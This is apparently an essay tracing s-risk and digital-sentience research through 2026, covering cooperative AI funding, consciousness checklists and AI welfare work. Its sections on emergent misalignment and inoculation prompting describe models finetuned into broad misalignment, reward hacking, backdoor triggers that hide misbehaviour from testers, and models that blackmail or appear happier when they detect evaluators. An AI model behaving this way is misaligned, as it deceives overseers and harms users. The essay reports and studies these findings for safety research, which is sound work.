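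Readers of the AAMAS work would probably not guess any of this, because Oesterheld and Conitzer motivated the work with the example of a war over oil and did not mention s-risks or suffering in the abstract, introduction or main definitions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) later published the work in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, extended it to promises that others can check afterwards, such as a commitment not to use certain weapons. When Nathaniel Sauerberg gave a talk on the subject in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* series, the announcement described the idea as a way for players to improve on a game when they disagree about how it would otherwise go.

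### A $15 million endowment for cooperative AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which hosted Sauerberg's talk, did more than any single paper to give this kind of research a place in academia. The foundation announced its creation in a *Nature* commentary on 4 May 2021, with a commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss charity. The charity described its purpose as supporting research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations". It has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

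*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, inspired the foundation's work. The paper treats cooperation as a problem at every scale, from driving on a motorway and scheduling a meeting to trade, peace and pandemics. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, wrote in its 2021 review that it had contributed to the field's growth by advising the Swiss charity. It is unclear how much this advice influenced the decision to endow the foundation.

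The Cooperative AI Foundation's prospective trustees gave it credibility that the institute lacked. An archived copy of its launch page lists among them Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* who now runs Anthropic.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also hosted a workshop on cooperative AI, and the foundation put its early announcements on the workshop's website. In 2021, two NeurIPS workshops accepted a paper by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Workshop papers carry less prestige than papers in the main programme, but the workshops gave the center's researchers an audience that their website had not reached.

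The first grants went to universities. The Cooperative AI Foundation promised $500,000 in its *Announcements* for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author, and the Swiss charity added $3 million. The laboratory was to develop game theory for advanced AI agents, and it advertised for doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. Another $200,000 supported Christian Schroeder de Witt's work in a laboratory on multi-agent learning at Oxford. Doctoral students could now study cooperation between AI systems under a professor, which had never been possible in s-risk research.

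Over time, s-risk researchers became a small part of a large field. Clifton and Oesterheld co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with more than 40 authors published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. In June 2026 the foundation opened a research fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the charity Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. Its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, invites proposals on test environments, networks of agents, systems for identity and reputation, and oversight. The announcement does not mention suffering or extortion, though extortion would fit under several of these headings.

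### Emergent misalignment

The institute's most prominent publication, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), had less to do with game theory. It reported that teaching a language model one bad habit can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Jan Betley, who works at the research group Truthful AI, wrote it with colleagues including Daniel Tan, whom the institute hired later in 2025, and Niels Warncke, who now leads empirical research at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

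They used finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. Surprisingly, the finetuned model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

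Several controls helped narrow down the cause. The summaries in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview* describe three of them:

- The researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The finetuned model then showed no emergent misalignment, so flawed code alone does not produce the effect.
- They compared the model with one that had been "jailbroken", or trained to accept harmful requests. The two behaved differently, so the effect is not simply a loss of the tendency to refuse.
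- They trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about the trigger could miss the problem.

The researchers also found the effect in other models, most strongly in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. But the finetuned models sometimes behaved well, and the rate of misaligned answers depends on which questions researchers ask.

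The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A later version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, was published in *Nature* in January 2026. It included results from subsequent studies and reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. No other research involving the institute has appeared in such a prestigious journal. Both abstracts present the finding as a problem for AI safety and alignment, and do not mention s-risks or suffering.

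Other researchers quickly extended the result. *School of Reward Hacks*, led by Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, trained GPT-4.1 on over a thousand examples of a model cheating on harmless tasks such as writing poetry. The trained model wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Another study by the institute trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, although none of the examples was obviously harmful.

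The Center on Long-Term Risk named OpenAI and Anthropic among those that followed up the original finding. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later research that found similar results in three families of openly available models after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Researchers could produce the effect with a rank-1 adapter, a very small adjustment to a model. Emergent misalignment had become a standard research topic within about a year.

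### Inoculation prompting

To prevent the effect without giving up finetuning, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Inoculation Prompting* asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. Six of the seven authors were affiliated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the seventh with the UK AI Security Institute.

Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment used maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model finetuned on these answers learns both habits. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then tested the model without it. GPT-4.1 answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish in the training examples, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

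They also tried a mixture of half Spanish and half French answers. Without inoculation, the finetuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

For emergent misalignment, they used three sets of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. Each had a control set of similar but harmless examples, which did not cause misalignment. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow task, so the one trained on insecure code wrote insecure code.

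Inoculation worked when the instruction described malice in general or subtle errors in code specifically. It did not work with a placebo that resembled the specific instruction but left out the errors. These comparisons suggest that inoculation works by describing the unwanted trait, not merely by adding text to the examples. In one of the original study's controls, the request for insecure code for a class may itself have acted as an inoculation, which would explain the result.

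The method also weakened a backdoor, the hidden trigger from the earlier experiments. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure answers, whose prompts each contained a trigger, with 6,000 secure ones. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without identifying the trigger, largely stopped it from causing broad misalignment. An instruction that mentioned only evil was much less effective.

Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers in rare cases, and an ordinary instruction about writing code could bring the misalignment back. Tan and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain it. They tested the method only with finetuning on example answers, and left open whether it would work with reinforcement learning.

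Anthropic researchers studied inoculation at the same time as Tan and colleagues, whom they credited with naming the technique and showing that it can prevent emergent misalignment. The Anthropic researchers also noted limits, including that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Other researchers tested the idea in reinforcement learning and found that it could reduce cheating. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, later work at Anthropic showed that inoculation could prevent both reward hacking (cheating to obtain a reward) and the broader misalignment that follows from it. This addressed a problem developers face when training real systems.

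ICLR published *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues, in 2026 under a slightly different title, and the UK AI Security Institute lists the paper among its research. The main text presents the method as a way to reduce the unwanted side effects that finetuning can have, and does not mention s-risks or suffering. The only hints of another motive are the name of the institute and an acknowledgement of funding from Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

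In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, a follow-up from the institute, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tried to fix two of the method's weaknesses. They found that prompts resembling the inoculation could still trigger the unwanted trait, and that the wanted trait became weaker under ordinary prompts. Both problems arise because every training example carries the same instruction, so the model never sees how to behave without it. They instead gave clearly safe examples a variety of ordinary prompts. A pool of safe examples equal to 5% of the data was enough if they repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training. Mistaking a bad example for a safe one teaches the model the unwanted trait as normal behaviour.

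### Why the institute studies malicious personas

The conference papers leave out the motive for this research, which the Center on Long-Term Risk gives on its website. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, staff wrote that they worry most about AI systems creating suffering deliberately. An indifferent system might kill people, but a sadistic or spiteful one might keep them alive to hurt them, which staff wrote could be "significantly worse than destruction of all value".

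A persona here is a set of traits that tend to occur together. Language models learn from human writing, in which someone who secretly sabotages code is also likely to be malicious in other ways. Training a model to sabotage code may therefore strengthen a whole character that it has already learned to imitate. If this explanation is right, researchers who understand personas could predict which training is likely to make a system cruel, and steer the system towards a better character.

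The institute reached this programme in two steps. In her earlier plan, Taylor proposed to look for "s-risk-conducive properties", traits that would make an AI system more likely to contribute to an s-risk, such as spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk and a tendency to make large threats. She was interested mainly in conflict between AI systems. The later agenda also covers systems that want to cause suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict, and so returns to malice, a subject that Clifton's agenda had set aside.

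The institute has also studied, in work not yet published, whether training a model on zero-sum games can make it spiteful in other situations. This is much closer to the original concern than the work on insecure code, but much harder to connect with an actual s-risk. Taylor acknowledged this difficulty when she wrote that nobody can currently simulate the high-stakes conflicts she had in mind. She was fairly uncertain whether findings about present models would apply to later ones, and thought the skills researchers gained might be more valuable than the findings.

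Taylor also wanted measurements that outsiders could use "without a deep knowledge of CLR's threat models", as a deliberate way to attract help. The institute had few well-defined problems to offer interested researchers, and a test for spite could give them one that didn't require having read about astronomical suffering.

In the first half of 2026 the institute's empirical researchers studied how models generalise personality traits, and supervised three projects with 15 trainees through an outside mentoring scheme. They then decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The institute also continued its work on safe Pareto improvements, with a workshop in February, a new agenda in April and a four-week online course planned for August. It said that very limited capacity was holding this work back.

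That agenda is aimed partly at AI companies. DiGiovanni plans to test whether language models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to write a pitch for technical staff. He gives the example of a developer who forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask. Safety teams may be reluctant to make any exception to such a rule, although DiGiovanni expects this one to add very little risk.

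### Did the subject travel with the methods?

A reader's view of the institute's purpose depends heavily on which text they open:

| Text | Where it appeared | Reason it gives for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Preface to Clifton's agenda | LessWrong | S-risks from conflict, especially threats |
| Introduction to Clifton's agenda | Institute's website | Catastrophic failures of cooperation |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | AAMAS and a journal | Better outcomes when delegates bargain |
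| Betley and colleagues (abstracts) | ICML and *Nature* | Safety and alignment of language models |
| Tan and colleagues | ICLR | Side effects of finetuning |
| *Model Persona Research Agenda* | Institute's website | AI systems that deliberately cause suffering |

Tan and colleagues were affiliated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose home page in November 2026 referred to "worst-case risks" from advanced AI and did not mention suffering.

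One reading is that the institute successfully translated its concerns into problems that machine learning researchers recognise, and that this achieved more in two years than a decade of essays had. Researchers normally leave their moral reasons out of technical papers anyway, and the institute does not need credit to achieve its aim. If Anthropic uses inoculation to stop its models from becoming malicious, the danger from malicious AI falls whether or not anyone at the company has heard of s-risks.

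The other reading is that the methods succeeded while their original subject, large-scale suffering, remained marginal. Outside researchers took up emergent misalignment as a problem of unpredictable training and inoculation as a remedy for cheating, and neither requires thinking about outcomes worse than extinction. In the published experiments, inoculation reduced misaligned answers to test questions, which is only weak evidence that it would prevent sadism in a powerful system. Some of the later work is even further from the institute's concerns. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper to which Warncke contributed, found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than in OpenAI.

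Anthropic's simultaneous work on inoculation counts against the more optimistic reading. If researchers there developed the technique independently, it would probably have spread without the institute, perhaps under another name. Safe Pareto improvements are a stronger case for an influence specific to s-risk research, because they address the extortion problem directly and have fewer obvious uses for an ordinary AI developer, but far fewer people work on them.

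By the measures of marginality used for philosophy, the second reading therefore fits the record better. The institute's researchers published in respected venues, gained outside users and formed ties to universities and companies, but s-risks did not become a topic that machine learning researchers discuss. The first reading could still be right about the institute's practical effect, which publications and citations do not measure.

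Technical success also gave researchers more places to work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor left in August 2025 for Forethought, another research organisation, because she expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities. Tan began a sabbatical with another alignment team in May 2026, and the institute said the move might become permanent.

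## 2021 to 2026: digital sentience enters universities and AI companies

The papers that s-risk researchers got into machine learning conferences did not mention suffering, whereas researchers on digital sentience asked in their titles whether machines could feel. Universities and AI companies began to take up that question between 2021 and 2026. At the start of the decade, research on digital sentience was scattered, and many contributors seemed unaware of one another.

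### What a library search found in 2020

Sentience Institute, a non-profit in New York, produced the first systematic review of work on whether robots, programs or simulations deserve moral consideration. For *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) searched four academic databases and Google Scholar. Their search terms included phrases about rights ("robot rights"), moral standing ("moral patient", "moral circle") and suffering ("suffering subroutines", "mind crime", "astronomical suffering"). They screened 2,692 results, including duplicates, and kept 294 after dropping blog posts, newspaper articles and texts that mentioned the subject only briefly.

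| Search terms | Items kept | Average citations per item |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | 146 | 20 |
| Moral standing | 171 | 24 |
| Suffering | 25 | 8, or 108 with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

Some items appeared in more than one group, so the groups add up to more than 294. Nearly a third of the items on rights were also in the group on moral standing, but only three of the 25 items on suffering were in either of the other groups. Bostrom's book had more than thirteen times as many citations as the other 24 items on suffering combined.

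The count excluded blog posts, which made up much of what s-risk researchers had written, so it is a poor measure of how much they had produced. It shows fairly well what a lecturer would have found in a library database. A search for the phrase "suffering subroutines" returned nothing in any of the four databases.

Harris and Anthis also scored 192 of the items on a scale from 1 (argues forcefully against moral consideration) to 5 (argues forcefully for it). The average was 3.8, but texts by computer scientists and computer engineers averaged 2.6. Both figures probably overstate support in the wider disciplines, because people who find the idea absurd rarely write about it.

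For *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Harris searched the full text of 270 of these items for names and phrases. Tomasik appeared in 8 of them, fewer than the Terminator (18) or Frankenstein (30). Bostrom appeared in 71, as many as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Harris did not check the matches by hand, so the numbers are approximate.

Some evidence also suggests that the place of publication matters. Political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig's 1981 article on possible legal futures for AI, published in the journal *Futures*, had 78 citations forty years later. Law professor Lawrence Solum's 1992 essay on whether an AI system could become a legal person had 628. Harris suggested that Solum's academic post and choice of a mainstream law review may explain the difference. Solum was also writing for a profession that already treats companies as persons, which must have made the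 question seem less odd.

Harris recommended that the field copy the publication strategies of its most successful contributors, engage with neighbouring disciplines, and set up its own journals, conferences and institutes.

Sentience Institute openly stated that reducing s-risks was a motive for this work. Pauketat (2021) wrote in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* that the institute's staff regarded "moral circle expansion", which means persuading people to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings, as "a key strategy for reducing s-risks". *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) discussed the wellbeing of all sentient beings but did not mention s-risks. By then the institute was publishing its surveys of public opinion in journals of psychology, public policy and human-computer interaction.

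### Minds with stronger claims than ours

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than people have. They coined the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They used "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more than a human's because its moral status is higher. The draft became a chapter in an Oxford volume on moral status in 2021.

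Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They could need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than a brain, so each would experience thousands of years in one calendar year. And software is easy to copy, so a small population of digital minds could soon outnumber humanity.

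Engineers might also remove limits that evolution placed on pleasure. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers of digital minds would not have this reason to make pain stronger than pleasure.

S-risk researchers had used several of the same premises to argue that suffering could multiply. Shulman and Bostrom mostly asked how much good digital minds could enjoy, though they also worried that companies might constantly delete "obsolete" minds and replace them with newer ones. They warned that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe. They also warned that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity, which gave readers who cared only about people a reason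 to keep reading.

### From a theory of consciousness to a checklist

None of this helped anyone decide whether a particular system was conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors proposed a method for doing so in the report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. The co-authors included philosophers, neuroscientists and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning.

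Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, set out the assumptions behind the report. The main one is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. They also assumed that current neuroscientific theories are broadly on the right track. The method then works roughly as follows:

1. Take a scientific theory that explains consciousness by how the brain processes information.
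2. Work out which kinds of processing the theory requires.
3. State each requirement, or "indicator", so that someone can check it against the design of an AI system.
4. Examine a system and note which indicators it satisfies.
5. Form a degree of confidence that the system is conscious. This depends on how closely its processing matches the indicators, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how likely computational functionalism is to be true.

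The report arrived at 14 indicators:

| Theory or feature | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | 2 | Processing of an input loops back on itself |
| Global workspace | 4 | A central store broadcasts information to every module |
| Higher-order theories | 4 | The system monitors which of its perceptions are reliable |
| Attention schema | 1 | The system has a model of its own attention |
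| Predictive processing | 1 | The system predicts its own inputs |
| Agency and embodiment | 2 | The system learns from feedback and pursues goals |

The 2023 report's criteria were much stricter than those of earlier attempts. Applying global workspace theory, for example, Tomasik had concluded that a robot was marginally sentient if it broadcast whichever sensor reading was most unusual. The 2023 report also requires attention flexible enough for the system to consult its modules one after another during a complex task, and Tomasik's robot would probably fail that test.

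The large language models of the time failed it too. They pass text through a stack of layers, which read from and write to a shared channel called the residual stream. This channel is a little like a global workspace, but if each module belongs to a particular layer, it does not broadcast to all of them, because earlier layers never receive what later ones write. If the modules are spread across many layers, nobody can tell them apart from the channel. Either way, the model lacks the required loops. Butlin, Long and their co-authors found no system that satisfied every indicator, and no obvious technical obstacle to building one.

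They deliberately ignored what a system says about itself. Behavioural tests tend to be "both human-centric and easy to fake", according to an article in The Conversation. A language model is trained on many human descriptions of feelings, so its claim to have them is weak evidence that it does.

Counting ticks on the checklist can be misleading. One system could satisfy the four global workspace indicators and nothing else, while another satisfies eight indicators but misses at least one in every row of the table. The second has twice as many ticks but isn't conscious under any theory on the list, while the first is conscious under global workspace theory. An assessor therefore has to weigh the theories against one another, and neuroscientists disagree about which is best.

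Even so, the method gave engineers something to inspect, and philosophers could dispute it. A revised version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Its 20 authors included David Chalmers. Saad and Bradley had used his thought experiment about replacing parts of a brain with chips. Some of the 20 returned to the subject in the same journal in *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026).

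Others extended the list. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) applies the approach to theories in which computation is not enough for consciousness. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) notes that the original work covers only how people could know whether a system is conscious, and proposes what they should do at different levels of evidence.

None of the 14 indicators concerns whether an experience would feel good or bad, which is what mattered most to Tomasik and Gloor. A system could satisfy all 14 and have only neutral experiences, such as seeing colours that it neither likes nor dislikes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* credits a 2024 paper by Campero with a separate list of indicators for good and bad experiences, but that paper came later and has received much less attention.

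### An argument that needs only a realistic possibility

The report aimed most directly at companies, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, came out in November 2024. In it, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will matter morally by about 2035. They wrote that a system might matter because it is conscious or because it is "robustly agentic", meaning that it pursues goals through something like beliefs, desires and plans. Some philosophers think that a being with desires can be harmed even if it feels nothing.

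Each route combines a moral premise with a factual one. For consciousness, the moral premise is that being conscious is enough to matter morally. The factual premise is that certain computations are enough for consciousness and that AI systems will soon perform them. Long and colleagues argued that nobody can responsibly rule out these premises, without claiming that they are true.

They gave an example in which computational functionalism has a 30 to 50% chance of being correct, and a particular system has a 30 to 50% chance of being conscious if functionalism is correct. The chance that the system is conscious is then at least 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and at most 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Chalmers made a similar calculation in 2023 and got 25% or more. These numbers are judgements, and a reader who gives functionalism a 2% chance will get a very different answer. The argument is still hard to dismiss,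 because few experts are confident enough to put any of the chances near zero.

Caviola, Saad and Millership (2026) report in *Digital Minds in 2025* on a survey of experts they conducted with collaborators. Most respondents gave at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and at least a 50% chance that it would exist by 2050.

Long and colleagues asked companies only to acknowledge that AI welfare is a serious issue, start assessing their systems, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. A 9% chance that a product can be wronged seems enough to justify these steps. They also warned that people who care for machines that feel nothing might neglect humans and animals who need help, or might give powerful AI systems legal rights and lose control of them.

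The case for prioritising s-risks needs a longer chain of reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that future systems have a 20% chance of being conscious, a 50% chance of having good or bad experiences if they are, and a 30% chance that the bad ones predominate. The chance that they mostly suffer is then 3%. If there is a 10% chance that such systems would exist in astronomical numbers with nobody stepping in to help, the total falls to 0.3%. Sceptics can dispute each extra step, though proponents can still argue that the stakes make up for the low probability. Accepting the conclusion would also mean moving money and careers away from other causes, whereas *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asks a company to start an assessment.

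### Centres, conferences and journals

The field gained institutions quickly after that. Jeff Sebo, a lead author of the 2024 report, directs New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The center held a summit in March 2025 and another in April 2026, which about 80 people attended. Robert Long runs Eleos AI, a non-profit devoted to AI welfare, which held a conference in Berkeley in November 2025 and planned a second for September 2026. At Cambridge, the psychologist Lucius Caviola started an initiative called Cambridge Digital Minds in early 2026, with a residential fellowship and an online course.

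Caviola also co-writes the *Digital Minds Newsletter*, which published its first issue in January 2026. Caviola and colleagues wrote there that digital minds had gone from a niche topic in 2025 to one that a growing number of researchers, developers and funders take seriously. Because they are promoting the field as well as reporting on it, the events they list are better evidence than their overall assessment.

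Journals also showed interest. *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* invited papers on evaluating AI consciousness, with a deadline in January 2026. The *Asian Journal of Philosophy* planned symposia on Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* and on the article "AI wellbeing". A call for papers matters to young philosophers because it shows that an editor wants work on the subject, and s-risk researchers have had little such encouragement.

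Machine learning venues appear less often in the newsletter. The California Institute for Machine Consciousness hosted a spring symposium of AAAI, a leading association for AI research, in April 2026. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, accepted two papers from Sentience Institute that year. Both concern how people respond to AI systems, which researchers can study without knowing whether the systems feel anything. Students could work on AI welfare under Butlin through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

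Newcomers could also apply for dedicated grants.

### Welfare assessments at Anthropic

The most visible change took place at Anthropic. Kyle Fish, a co-author of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, left Eleos for the company in autumn 2024 and works there on AI welfare. In 2025 Anthropic let Eleos assess Claude Opus 4 and let some models end distressing conversations.

Anthropic also began to include welfare findings in its system cards. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (Caviola, Millership and Saad, 2026), the card for Claude Opus 4.6 devotes eight pages to the subject. In interviews before its release, the model asked for a say in decisions and said it should have some moral weight. Researchers also observed "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers in apparent distress. When they examined its internal activity,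 they found patterns associated with panic, anxiety and frustration.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers identified 171 "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, patterns inside the model that correspond to emotions, as Will, Mitch and colleagues reported in the newsletter's mid-2026 issue. These patterns are closer to what the early s-risk writers worried about than a checklist for consciousness is. The model cheated and blackmailed more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, and less often when they strengthened the one for calm. The researchers did not claim that Claude feels anything, but suggested that treating a model as if it had emotions might make it safer, which a company can do for purely practical reasons.

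An obvious problem with Anthropic's assessments is that the company trains the models it interviews. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to have learned how to answer welfare questions instead of reflecting on its own states. He also pointed to measurements of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, that looked markedly happier once it detected that the welfare team was asking. Claude Mythos 5's own responses included a request that Anthropic check its statements against evidence from inside the system.

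Outside review helps only a little. Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist also took part in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, but Eleos is Fish's former employer, and Long and Fish wrote the 2024 report together. In such a small field, it may be hard to find a qualified reviewer with no ties to the company.

Google moved more slowly. In 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that one of its chatbots was sentient. In 2024 it advertised for a scientist to work on questions including machine consciousness, and in 2025 some of its researchers organised a conference on the subject. In 2026 Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who writes about AI consciousness. That year Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind published a paper on how a society could agree on how to treat AI systems while its members disagree about whether those systems are conscious.

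### Suleyman's objection and other resistance

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He thought that systems that merely seem conscious are dangerous because users may become attached to them or campaign for their rights. He also wrote that there is "zero evidence" that current systems are conscious. Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barriers to building conscious systems in the near future.

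No system in the 2023 report satisfied every indicator, which supports Suleyman's doubts about current models. But by the report's method, satisfying some indicators is weak evidence of consciousness, so "zero" is too strong. Suleyman's practical advice, such as not making a chatbot plead for its life, applies whether or not the chatbot feels anything. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* also warned against machines that people wrongly take to be conscious.

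The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living things and has little to do with computation, though he says it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility of conscious AI altogether. Pope Leo XIV wrote in a 2026 encyclical that AI systems do not feel joy or pain. Bengio, who helped write the indicator papers, opposes legal rights for AI systems because such rights might stop people from shutting down a dangerous system.

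Governments have done very little. According to Caviola and colleagues, a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that AI welfare receives the least governance coverage of 24 kinds of AI risk. Digital minds were also missing from the American administration's AI plans, the British government's action plan and the statement from the 2025 Paris summit. One exception is the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which lists risks to non-human welfare among those that developers should consider. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons.

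University support has also proved fragile. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whose researchers had worked on digital minds as well as longtermism, closed in 2025.

AI safety researchers were not always interested either. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) noted that a well-known 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors did not mention AI suffering. Fernandez and colleagues attributed the neglect to uncertainty about whether machines can be conscious, policymakers' unfamiliarity with the subject, and competition from more immediate problems. By 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, had published an index of "functional wellbeing" that measures which experiences models treat as good or bad for them. Kindness and creative work raised the score, and insults lowered it.

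### What happened to suffering

Tomasik and Gloor had asked how to prevent vast suffering among future minds. Most of the work since 2021 has instead been about whether a particular kind of system, often one already on the market, is conscious.

Long and colleagues concentrated on consciousness rather than valence, the goodness or badness of an experience, because the science of consciousness is more developed and because consciousness may be enough for moral status anyway. Chalmers goes further and argues that a conscious being matters morally even if nothing feels good or bad to it. But someone worried about s-risks also needs to consider valence, because a trillion minds to which nothing felt good or bad might have moral status, but their existence would not be a catastrophe.

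Some researchers continued to write about suffering. The philosopher Leonard Dung followed his article on the subject with a book, *Saving Artificial Minds*, on why preventing AI suffering should be a global priority. Other researchers tested whether language models would give up points in a game to avoid a penalty described as pain. This is a clever way to look for valence in behaviour, but a model could also make the trade because its training text describes how people behave when something hurts.

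Estimates of the number of digital minds also became much smaller. Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds of millions could exist by the early 2030s. Sotala and Gloor's figure of 10^25 for a single star is more than a million billion times as large. Even if all of Shiller's minds suffered, they would be far fewer than the hundreds of billions of vertebrates that *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* says farming, research and similar industries kill each year. Their suffering would be a serious moral problem, but well short of an s-risk.

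The older ideas still appear in places. Long and colleagues warned that the number of AI systems that matter morally could grow almost instantly, and cited Tomasik's 2011 essay on space colonisation, Gloor's 2016 report, Bostrom and Metzinger in a footnote. Shulman and Bostrom thanked Gloor and Max Daniel for comments on their draft, as well as Beckstead and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Bradford Saad, who had written about digital suffering with Bradley in 2022, became one of the newsletter's editors.

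In March 2026 the newsletter's job list included research posts at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Caviola and colleagues described as turning to "s-risk-motivated empirical AI safety research". Someone who came to the subject through a university course on digital minds could learn of the center from a job advertisement.

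## 2020 to 2026: who paid, who withdrew and what the money favoured

S-risk research and digital sentience research have relied on some of the same donors. One of them, the Swiss charity Macroscopic Ventures, has supported the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation and New York University's work on animal and AI minds. Public documents show that the institute's budget grew considerably after 2020, despite a sudden shortfall in 2022, but not how much Macroscopic gave it.

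### The institute's budget

| Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $994,000 | Planned spending |
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £1.72 million | Actual spending by the new British charity |
| 2023 | £1.98 million | Planned spending |
| 2023 | £2.01 million | Actual spending |
| 2024 | $3.75 million | Planned spending, without the institute's grant fund |
| 2026 | $400,000 | Money the institute still hoped to raise |

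The plans come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2023 and its *Budget* for 2024, which also gives a lower median estimate of $2.86 million. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they mix currencies and the Effective Altruism Foundation paid some of the institute's costs. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted the $400,000 for 2026 on top of its other funds, not as a whole year's budget, to hire three to five people, pay for computing and keep a year's spending in reserve.

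The shortfall came at the end of 2022. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), the institute blamed unnamed "recent events", possibly the collapse that November of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes. The institute cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and staff volunteered for pay cuts, which left enough money for six months. It asked donors for at least $750,000, which would give it nine months and time to apply to a large funder.

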